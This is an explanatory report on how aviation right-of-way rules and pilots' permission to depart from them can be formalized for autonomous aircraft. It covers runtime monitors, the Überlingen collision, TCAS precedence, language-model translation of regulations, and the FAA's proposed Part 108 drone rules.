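Consider the 2011 case, in which the oncoming aircraft banks to its left. A monitor that checks □(oncomingTraffic → turnRight) would raise an alarm if the pilot made the safer left turn, but would raise no alarm if the pilot made the more dangerous right turn.

This problem is worse if the monitor can take control. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted program, such as one based on machine learning, and hands control to a simpler trusted program when a property fails. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove three examples safe. Their proofs assume nothing about how the untrusted program works except limits on its speed.

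In one example, a drone meets another head-on, and the trusted program moves it sideways. The monitor must hand over control while the distance between the drones is still greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the distance they must keep, V the maximum speed of each, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between the monitor's checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With D at 50 metres, V at 20 metres a second, A at 4 metres per second squared and checks every half second, the trusted program takes over at 270 metres.

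The safety property in this example depends only on distance, so it does not distinguish a move to the left from a move to the right. This allows justified departures from the head-on rule, but it also means the proof does not cover that rule. If a designer used the rule itself as the property, the monitor would take control from a program that was turning left for a good reason.

Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, give a monitor a ranking of duties. Their system compares what controllers and pilots say on the radio with what the aircraft do. Normally a pilot must follow the controller's instruction, but ICAO's procedures put a TCAS collision advisory above it. Two of the formulas, in simplified notation, are:

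□(climbAdvisory → ◇≤5s climbing)

□(advisoryActive → ¬controllerOrdersDescent)

The researchers tested these on a reconstruction of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. At 21:34:56, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the crew of a Tupolev, but they were descending on the controller's instruction and continued to descend. The monitor flagged the crew's response at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision, and two seconds later it flagged the controller's second order to descend. It also flagged the crew's failure to report the advisory. A monitor that checked only obedience to the controller would have found nothing wrong.

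The formulas do not apply the ranking everywhere. Another formula requires an aircraft to start descending within a set time after its pilot reads back an instruction to descend. If an advisory to climb arrives after the readback but before the descent begins, a crew that correctly climbs would violate the formula as printed. Ending the formula with "descending or under a climb advisory" would fix this, but the designer has to find every formula that needs such an exception.

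On real traffic, the monitor's performance depends heavily on how accurately it interprets speech. In three busy hours at an airport near Pittsburgh, human annotators found 12 violations, mostly involving readbacks. The best version found 92% of them (recall), and 79% of its alarms were correct (precision), which corresponds to 11 violations found and three false alarms. None of this traffic included a collision advisory, so only the Überlingen reconstruction tested the formulas for such advisories.

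An advisory is also an unusually easy case, because a device detects the danger and chooses the manoeuvre. For a left turn that the pilot chose, a monitor would need to check separately whether the turn broke the rule and whether the breach was justified. It could record the breach, then use a program like DAIDALUS to calculate whether a right turn would have kept the aircraft well clear of the traffic. If so, the monitor would raise an alarm. If not, it would log the breach for the written report and raise an alarm only if the aircraft did not resume following the rule once the traffic had passed. None of the monitors described here does this.

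Even such a monitor could misjudge the pilot's reasons. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that certification must sometimes consider why a system acted as well as what it did. They contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. Position and speed look the same in both cases, so a monitor needs access to the program's beliefs to tell the cases apart.

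### Too long, or too ambiguous?

In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues raise the most direct objection to formalizing the rules of the air. They consider it impractical to formalize all 15,000 or so words of the British rules, because some passages have several possible interpretations. They also think that requirements referring to a pilot of a certain skill cannot currently be formalized.

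Length is the weaker part of this objection. The Liverpool thesis of 2012 had already covered sixty rules, and 15,000 words is not long for a technical specification. Ambiguity is harder to deal with, but it does not prevent formalization. As Sogokon and colleagues describe, researchers who formalized German traffic rules had to decide what it means to "endanger" a driver behind, a step they called concretisation. NASA did the same for "head-on, or nearly so". This produces a precise version of one interpretation, but leaves open who has the authority to choose that interpretation. When people take a driving test, the examiner applies an interpretation of the rules without having to write it down.

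Fisher and colleagues concede much of this, writing in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that a tool could check. Their answer is to design the aircraft's software so that one component built for checking, such as a rational agent, makes all the important decisions. Engineers can then verify whatever rules they manage to formalize and inspect the reasons for a decision. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds that machine learning should be confined to jobs that are hard to describe in logic, such as recognizing objects in images. He compares choosing a technique to choosing a person for the same job, because in both cases one should ask how to check the decisions.

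This answers the complaint that an autonomous system cannot be inspected. It does not settle what the rules mean, and the system may still rely on the part that is hardest to check to recognize danger.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) follows the same approach. The paper is dated October 2022 but appeared online in June 2026. Its example is a rover in a nuclear waste store. A rational agent makes the decisions, and all the system's information passes through it and a component called the Explainer. AJPF can check the agent if it is written in Gwendolen.

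The Explainer would answer two kinds of question. An operator could ask why the rover went to one waypoint and not another, and the answer would cite the obstacle it believed was in the way. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go somewhere, and the agent would test the instruction internally and report which safety rule blocked it. If the system were adapted to an aircraft, an examiner could use the second kind of question to explore, before any flight, when the agent would refuse to break a rule. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

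### Language models as translators

People wrote all the formulas described so far. In Luvini and colleagues' monitor, a language model turns radio speech into facts, but it does not write the rules. If language models could also translate regulations into logic, the length of the regulations would no longer be much of an obstacle.

None of the recent studies found for this report translates the Rules of the Air themselves. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models to translate 15 varied requirements into temporal logic and explain the formulas in ordinary language. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a two-step translation for software requirements, including aerospace requirements. A language model first breaks a sentence down into a structured intermediate form,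 which the system then converts into a formula. Such methods might suit a rule like the one on taxiing without permission, but Newcomb and Ochoa's 15 requirements are too few to show how well the methods would work on an entire regulation, where one article can change the effect of all the others.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) translates a drone operator's instructions and notes that many earlier studies tested such systems without modelling airspace regulations.

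*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) has the best aviation result, and it does not use the regulations. It learns rules about collisions on runways and taxiways from accident and incident reports and from recordings of routine traffic. Language and vision models extract facts from the reports and from airport images. A logic program searches for rules that cover the incidents but none of the routine cases, and the system discards data it cannot reconcile with the rest. The learned rules achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for a language model alone.

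The sample rules contain no exceptions, and the method has little data from which to learn them. To learn that an aircraft may escape a fire by entering a runway without clearance, the method would need examples of aircraft doing so justifiably. Routine traffic hardly ever includes such cases, and the method uses incident reports only as examples of unsafe behavior.

Exceptions are a known difficulty in legal translation generally. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading language models fail on chains of the form "A applies unless B, unless C overrides B". In aviation, for example, a pilot near an aerodrome turns left unless the controller authorizes a right turn, but that exception does not apply if traffic makes the right turn dangerous. The study dates from July 2026, so newer models may do better. Its remedy is to have a language model write the rules once and a logic solver apply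 them.

A suitable target language also exists. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into a logic with operators for obligation (O), prohibition (F) and permission (P), in which one rule can defeat another. The core of a departure clause could look like this:

trafficOnRight ⇒ O(giveWay)

immediateDanger ⇒ P(¬giveWay)

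Here ⇒ means "normally implies", and the second rule outranks the first. This adds the "may" that the temporal logic of 2011 lacked. The phrase "to the extent necessary" would still need a definition, and the study is not about aviation.

Language models can also judge conduct directly. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed a conflict between an aircraft on a straight approach to land and another that turned in front of it. The model labelled this a right-of-way violation and described the first pilot's radio call announcing the conflict as "correct airmanship". That pilot had broken no rule, so the example does not test whether the model can recognize a justified breach.

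### Learned pilots

A learned pilot is a program that learns to fly through reinforcement learning, which means practising in simulation and collecting rewards. Nobody writes its plans, so whether it follows a right-of-way rule depends on what it was rewarded for.

In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), drones learn to keep apart by changing speed. A drone loses one point if it comes within the distance of a near mid-air collision. Beyond that distance, the penalty shrinks steadily to zero at the point where the two aircraft are well clear. Smaller penalties discourage flying close to the speed limits and any change of speed. None of these penalties depends on right of way, so a drone with priority loses as many points for getting too close as one that should have given way. The penalty for changing speed is slightly similar to the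 duty to hold course and speed, but it applies to both aircraft. Because the drones cannot turn, they could not obey the head-on rule even if the rewards included it.

No study found from 2025 or 2026 tests whether a learned pilot complies with right-of-way rules, and none of the translation or learning studies described here handles a pilot's permission to depart from the Rules of the Air. Researchers could build a basic compliance test with existing tools, using Carreño and colleagues' definitions to label simulated encounters as head-on, converging or overtaking, then counting how often aircraft required to give way did so. Testing departures would also require encounters in which every lawful manoeuvre leads to a collision, and others in which this only appears to be true.

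Evaluations of working aircraft software still concentrate on collisions. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) compares ways of choosing an avoidance manoeuvre for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, using an exact model of its flight controller. Each of 10,000 encounters runs twice, once with a manoeuvre and once without. The other aircraft, a helicopter, aeroplane, ultralight or hot-air balloon, follows the same path both times, so it never reacts to the drone, as in the Liverpool model of 2012. The drone first detects it less than a kilometre away and under 20 seconds before their closest approach. The measure is the risk of a near collision, so a drone that crossed just ahead of a balloon without coming dangerously close would presumably count as a success, even if it broke the rule against passing in front of an aircraft with the right of way.

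## 2002 to 2026: who may depart from the rules when no pilot is aboard

The departure clauses give their permission to a pilot in command, but researchers designed much of the software described so far to fly without one. Even with pilots in the cockpit, aviation law had already let TCAS, the collision alarm in airliners, settle part of the question of who may depart from the rules. Its place in those rules became clear worldwide only after an accident.

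### A warning that outranks the controller

In the Überlingen collision of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision avoidance system (TCAS) advised them to climb. The controller, in Zurich, had noticed the conflict late and gave the instruction only seven seconds before the TCAS advisory. The crew of the other aircraft, a DHL cargo Boeing 757, followed a TCAS advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending when they collided.

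The TCAS units in two aircraft exchange messages so that they don't send both crews the same way. This solves the coordination problem behind the head-on rule only if both crews obey. The German accident investigators found that the international and national instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid.

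In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The European rules of the air, SERA, now impose the same duty. American law already permitted such deviations under 14 CFR 91.123, which lets a pilot deviate from an air traffic control clearance after getting an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to a TCAS advisory.

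Because 91.123 lists a TCAS advisory separately from an emergency, a pilot who responds to an advisory does not have to show that there was an emergency. The advisory is enough, even if it later turns out that the aircraft would have missed each other. For TCAS, then, the law allows a program's mistaken belief to justify a departure, which was the question raised by the formula with B(danger) as its trigger.

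The European rule also covers conditions that are missing from the Liverpool formulas. Pilots must change their flight path no more than the advisory requires, return promptly to their clearance when the conflict is over, and notify the controller as soon as their workload permits. Even "no more than the advisory requires" is measurable, because TCAS shows the crew which rates of climb or descent will satisfy the advisory.

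European pilots can still use their judgement and disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for example if climbing would make it stall. The American permission covers clearances but not the right-of-way rules. This limit rarely matters, because TCAS II advises only climbs and descents, while the right-of-way rules mostly prescribe turns.

### Landing without a clearance

With TCAS, the crew normally flies the advised manoeuvre, although the autopilot can do so on some Airbus airliners. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft first certified in 2020, takes over the whole flight. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot appears to be incapacitated. Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engines. It broadcasts its intentions by radio but can't interpret a controller's reply, so it doesn't wait for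 permission to land.

Garmin reported the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency in December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. According to the aircraft's operator, both pilots remained capable of flying but chose to leave the system on, and it landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The system nevertheless broadcast automated radio messages saying that the pilot was incapacitated. The messages were wrong, but landing at once was still a reasonable response.

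At an American airport with a working control tower, 14 CFR 91.129 requires a clearance to land. If Autoland lands without one while a pilot is conscious, the departure clause in 91.3 covers the breach fairly easily, because there is an emergency and the pilot in command has decided to let the system continue. If the pilot is unconscious, nobody aboard can use that clause. The passenger who pressed the button is not the pilot in command, and the FAA certified Autoland as equipment, not as a pilot in command. An aircraft in distress has the right of way over other traffic, but this does not replace the clearance to land.

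The FAA seems very unlikely to pursue anyone over such a landing. The gap is tolerable because the alternative is almost certainly a crash, so the designers could decide once, when they chose the conditions for starting the system, whether breaking the rules was necessary. A delivery drone that meets a helicopter has more options, including some lawful ones.

### A pilot on the ground

Regulators at first kept the pilot in command for drones but moved that person to the ground. Part 107, the American rules for drones under 55 pounds, requires a remote pilot in command for each flight. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* calls this person "directly responsible" for the operation and its "final authority", the same terms 91.3 uses for a pilot in the cockpit.

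Section 107.21 lets the remote pilot depart from the rules of Part 107 under essentially the same conditions as 91.3. This works as long as the remote pilot can control the drone. Suppose the control link fails and the drone is flying home by itself when a helicopter crosses its route. The software can still manoeuvre the drone, but only the remote pilot, who has lost control of it, has the legal power to depart from the rules.

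ICAO also insisted on a remote pilot. Its 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft defined an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. ICAO expected only remotely piloted aircraft to join international civil aviation in the foreseeable future. Annex 2 accordingly has an appendix for remotely piloted aircraft, and its clause on departing from the rules still refers to the pilot in command.

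The European Union's 2019 drone regulation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It does not allow such flights in its "open" category, which covers low-risk flying without prior authorization, but an operator may seek authorization for them in the "specific" category. The operator must then allocate the remote pilot's tasks in some other way, which include avoiding any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and ending the flight if continuing it would endanger others.

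SERA gives the pilot in command permission to depart from the rules of the air, in almost the same words as Annex 2, but this permission is not on the list of tasks to allocate. An operator can therefore assign the duty to avoid collisions to software, but it isn't clear who may break a rule to avoid one. European guidance limits this problem by not counting a flight as autonomous merely because it has lost its control link. The United Kingdom kept the same definition and allocation of tasks when it left the EU.

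### Part 108 and the missing pilot

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules that would not require a pilot. Part 108 would govern drones that fly beyond visual line of sight, too far away for anyone controlling them to see. They would fly mostly at or below 400 feet, and some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Operators currently need individual approvals for such flights. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator managing 20 separate waivers.

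The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The FAA argues in the proposal's preamble, quoted in DroneXL (2025), that drones increasingly rely on technology and have nobody aboard who could ensure the safety of the flight. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarizes the change as moving responsibility from the individual remote pilot to the organization.

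The preamble calls the supervisor the "final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all the operator's drones. Sections 91.3 and 107.19 use the same phrase for the person in charge of a single aircraft. Under Part 108, a package delivery permit would allow a fleet of up to 100 drones, according to Pilot Institute. A supervisor can set policy for a fleet that size but can hardly decide each drone's maneuvers from moment to moment.

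The flight coordinator is closer to the aircraft but would have limited control over it. According to DroneXL, the proposal rules out joysticks, pedals and throttles, and allows buttons or touchscreens only for simple commands such as changing speed, altitude or heading. A heading command would be enough for the left turn in the 2011 study, if the coordinator noticed the other aircraft's bank in time. But one coordinator may oversee several drones, and a drone needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. Greg Reverdiau of Pilot Institute told Commercial UAV News that the proposal leaves "no room for a pilot in the loop".

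### Emergency deviations under Part 108

The proposal seems to expect departures from the rules. According to Pilot Institute's summary, the operator must report emergency deviations within ten days. This is closer to the British order of 2009 than to 91.3 and 107.21, which require a report only on request.

Pilot Institute does not identify who may decide to deviate from a rule. It is most likely the operations supervisor, given the "final authority" wording, or perhaps the operator as a company. None of the accounts of the proposal mentions permission for the software to deviate. In a sudden encounter, however, often only the software could act in time. The software would then break the rule, and the company would report the breach and be responsible for it.

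This arrangement could work, and one advantage over a human pilot is that, before an emergency, an operator can examine how the software chooses, with methods like those the Liverpool researchers used on Ethan. However, all three departure clauses described at the start apply to the circumstances of a particular flight. If nobody assesses those circumstances as they arise, the designers have to decide in advance what counts as an emergency and how far the drone may depart from the rules. According to Nilsson's summary, coordinators must not have more aircraft than they can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. That limit helps only if an emergency leaves time for a person to respond.

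### Right of way by radio signal

The same proposal would change the right-of-way rules in 14 CFR 91.113. Today a drone under Part 107 must yield to all other aircraft. A new paragraph (h) would give Part 108 drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the proposal for comment, lists them. As a formula, the rule is:

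dronePriority ↔ (¬broadcasting ∧ ¬classBorC ∧ ¬airportTraffic ∧ ¬category5)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". The four terms describe the crewed aircraft:

- **broadcasting:** it is transmitting its position by ADS-B Out, the standard system for this, or by another approved electronic conspicuity device, such as a portable beacon.
- **classBorC:** it is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
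- **airportTraffic:** it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- **category5:** it is over an area in the highest of five classes of population density.

If all four are false, the drone has priority and the crewed aircraft must yield.

Most of the rules discussed so far are easy for a pilot to apply and hard to program, but this formula is largely the reverse. It does not depend on which aircraft is on the right, whether they are meeting head-on or which one can manoeuvre more easily. NASA's researchers needed positions, velocities and several thresholds to define right of way between two aeroplanes, whereas a program applying this formula needs a radio receiver, a map and some way to recognize airport traffic. According to Pilot Institute, Category 5 means being within half a mile of a group of at least 2,500 people. A drone can look up its population category in a database,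 but a pilot looking down from a small aeroplane would have to guess.

The broadcasting test also replaces much of the duty to "see and avoid". AOPA's (2025) comments on the proposal quote a provision requiring drones to detect and avoid non-broadcasting aircraft in Class B and C airspace. The FAA's notice describes a similar requirement over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, a drone could comply by responding only to aircraft whose signals it receives, and such a drone would not detect an aeroplane that isn't broadcasting.

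An aircraft may also send a signal that the drone doesn't receive. Suppose a helicopter is broadcasting its position from behind a ridge. It has the right of way because it is broadcasting, but the ridge blocks the signal, so neither aircraft yields and the drone breaks the rule. Or suppose the helicopter's transmitter has failed without the pilot noticing. The drone now has the right of way, but the pilot believes the helicopter does, so neither aircraft yields and the pilot unknowingly breaks the rule. The FAA evidently recognized the second problem, because it asks in its notice whether the devices can warn a user when they aren't working.

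### Two provisions that do not match

The proposal divides right of way between 91.113(h), which says when the drone has priority, and a new section 108.195, which says when the drone must yield. AOPA noticed that 108.195 does not mention Class B and C airspace or population density. Another mismatch concerns areas near power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, which the proposal calls "shielded areas" and where it assumes no crewed aircraft will fly. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's analysis, *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), reports that drones in shielded areas would have priority even over aircraft that are broadcasting, but the exceptions in 91.113(h) do not state this.

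The two provisions, as AOPA and NAAA describe them, give these results:

| Crewed aircraft | Drone has priority under 91.113(h) | Drone must yield under 108.195 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, over open country | No | Yes |
| Silent, over open country | Yes | No |
| Silent, landing at an airport | No | Yes |
| Silent, crossing Class B airspace | No | Not stated |
| Silent, over a Category 5 area | No | Not stated |
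| Broadcasting, within 50 feet of a power line | No | No |

In the last three rows, the drone has neither priority nor a stated duty to yield. The older geometric rules might supply that duty, and AOPA infers that the FAA meant drones to yield in Class B and C airspace. The FAA's later notice supports that reading. But a drone programmed with 108.195 alone would not yield there. Formalization exposes this kind of fault quickly, since NASA's 2012 test for an effective rule is whether exactly one aircraft always has priority.

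Paragraph (h) may also conflict with the rest of 91.113. AOPA thinks most of paragraph (h) would override paragraphs (a) to (g), although the proposal does not state this. An aeroplane with a complete electrical failure, for example, could be both in distress and silent. Paragraph (c), on aircraft in distress, would then give priority to the aeroplane, and paragraph (h) would give it to the drone. The pilot could rely on the departure clause and refuse to yield, but that would not make the drone move. Similarly, a silent balloon over open country would have to yield to a drone, although balloons can barely steer.

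### The argument over who should carry the equipment

One argument for the proposal is the benefit of the flights themselves. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, provided that the FAA gets the safety design right. The FAA also has a legal mandate to make such flights routine, but every way of keeping them apart from crewed aircraft costs somebody money. The agency considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost and burden. Some commenters objected that the alternative, equipping drones to detect every aircraft, was prohibitively expensive and unproven.

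The proposal is a compromise between these options. Crewed aircraft that choose not to broadcast would lose their priority in some places. This makes some sense, because requiring a drone to give way to an aircraft it can't detect doesn't protect anybody.

The same reasoning applies to the pilots of crewed aircraft, and this is the proposal's weakest point. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled how well pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots could spot small drones near airports. Their chance of spotting a drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those many hobbyists fly. Under the proposal, these pilots would have to give way to the drones.

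Electronics would not help them much. Part 108 drones would not transmit ADS-B, and their traffic management service would work only between drones, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025). The drones would broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate, but DroneXL notes that crewed aircraft have no means of receiving it. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, lists this "one-way visibility gap" among the main concerns. When an aeroplane that transmits no signal meets a drone that relies on radio signals, neither can reliably detect the other. Giving one of them the right of way therefore does little to prevent a collision, although it settles who is at fault if one happens.

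AOPA's broader objection is that right of way has always depended on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. Many drones can stop, hover or change direction abruptly, so AOPA argues that they should give way. It also estimates that at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system, so they cannot carry ADS-B Out. Portable beacons might suit some of them, but the FAA had not yet settled a specification. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that the airline pilots' union ALPA also objects. The groups that joined AOPA represent firefighting, agricultural and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists, many of whom regularly fly below 500 feet, where the FAA assumes there is little crewed traffic.

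AOPA wants every drone flying beyond visual line of sight to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, in all airspace. It accepts that this would be expensive but thinks the newcomers should pay. It allows a few exceptions. For example, a drone hovering beside a structure to inspect it might reasonably stay in place while a passing aircraft goes around it, as long as the drone is highly visible. AOPA also supports portable beacons as one layer of protection.

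European law separates the duty to be electronically conspicuous from the question of who has priority, while the American proposal combines them. In designated drone airspace, called U-space, SERA requires crewed aircraft without an air traffic control service to make themselves electronically conspicuous. A pilot who fails to do so breaks that rule, but the drone operator must still avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. The signal is only a safety measure, so a pilot whose transmitter fails does not lose priority, though a drone without another kind of sensor still can't detect that pilot's aircraft.

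### The rule in December 2026

The FAA had received about 3,100 comments by October 2025, more than half of which discussed right of way. In January 2026 it held two listening sessions with manufacturers and industry associations, then reopened the comment period for 14 days. In the reopening notice, the FAA acknowledged complaints that the proposal would make right of way confusing by varying it from place to place. The notice's seven questions all concern ways of making crewed aircraft electronically detectable, such as which devices exist, how soon they could reach the market and which technical standard should apply. They do not cover what a drone should do when every lawful manoeuvre is unsafe.

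A later report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. The law required the FAA to issue it within 16 months of publishing the proposal, by 7 December. Ryan reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review.
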